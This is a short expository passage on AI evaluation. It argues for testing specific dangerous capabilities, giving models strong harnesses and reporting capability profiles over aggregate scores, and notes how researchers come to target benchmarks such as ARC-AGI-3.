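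Judging risk requires tests of particular dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to design a pandemic virus or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI. Such an AI would be dangerous even if it couldn't remember yesterday's conversation, and averaging its scores across ten abilities could obscure the dangerous one. Testers should also give the model the best harness they can build, since an attacker would do the same. Speed of learning also matters, because a model that lacks a dangerous skill today might acquire it after release.

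A profile of abilities guides research better than a total score because it shows what is missing. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories, for example, identified a specific problem. Chollet's measure rewards researchers for building better learners instead of adding practice for one test, but researchers start to target every concrete version of it, and AI systems mastered ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of its launch. Researchers who want to cure diseases or predict earthquakes don't need a human benchmark because they can measure success at the task itself, as AlphaFold's designers did.
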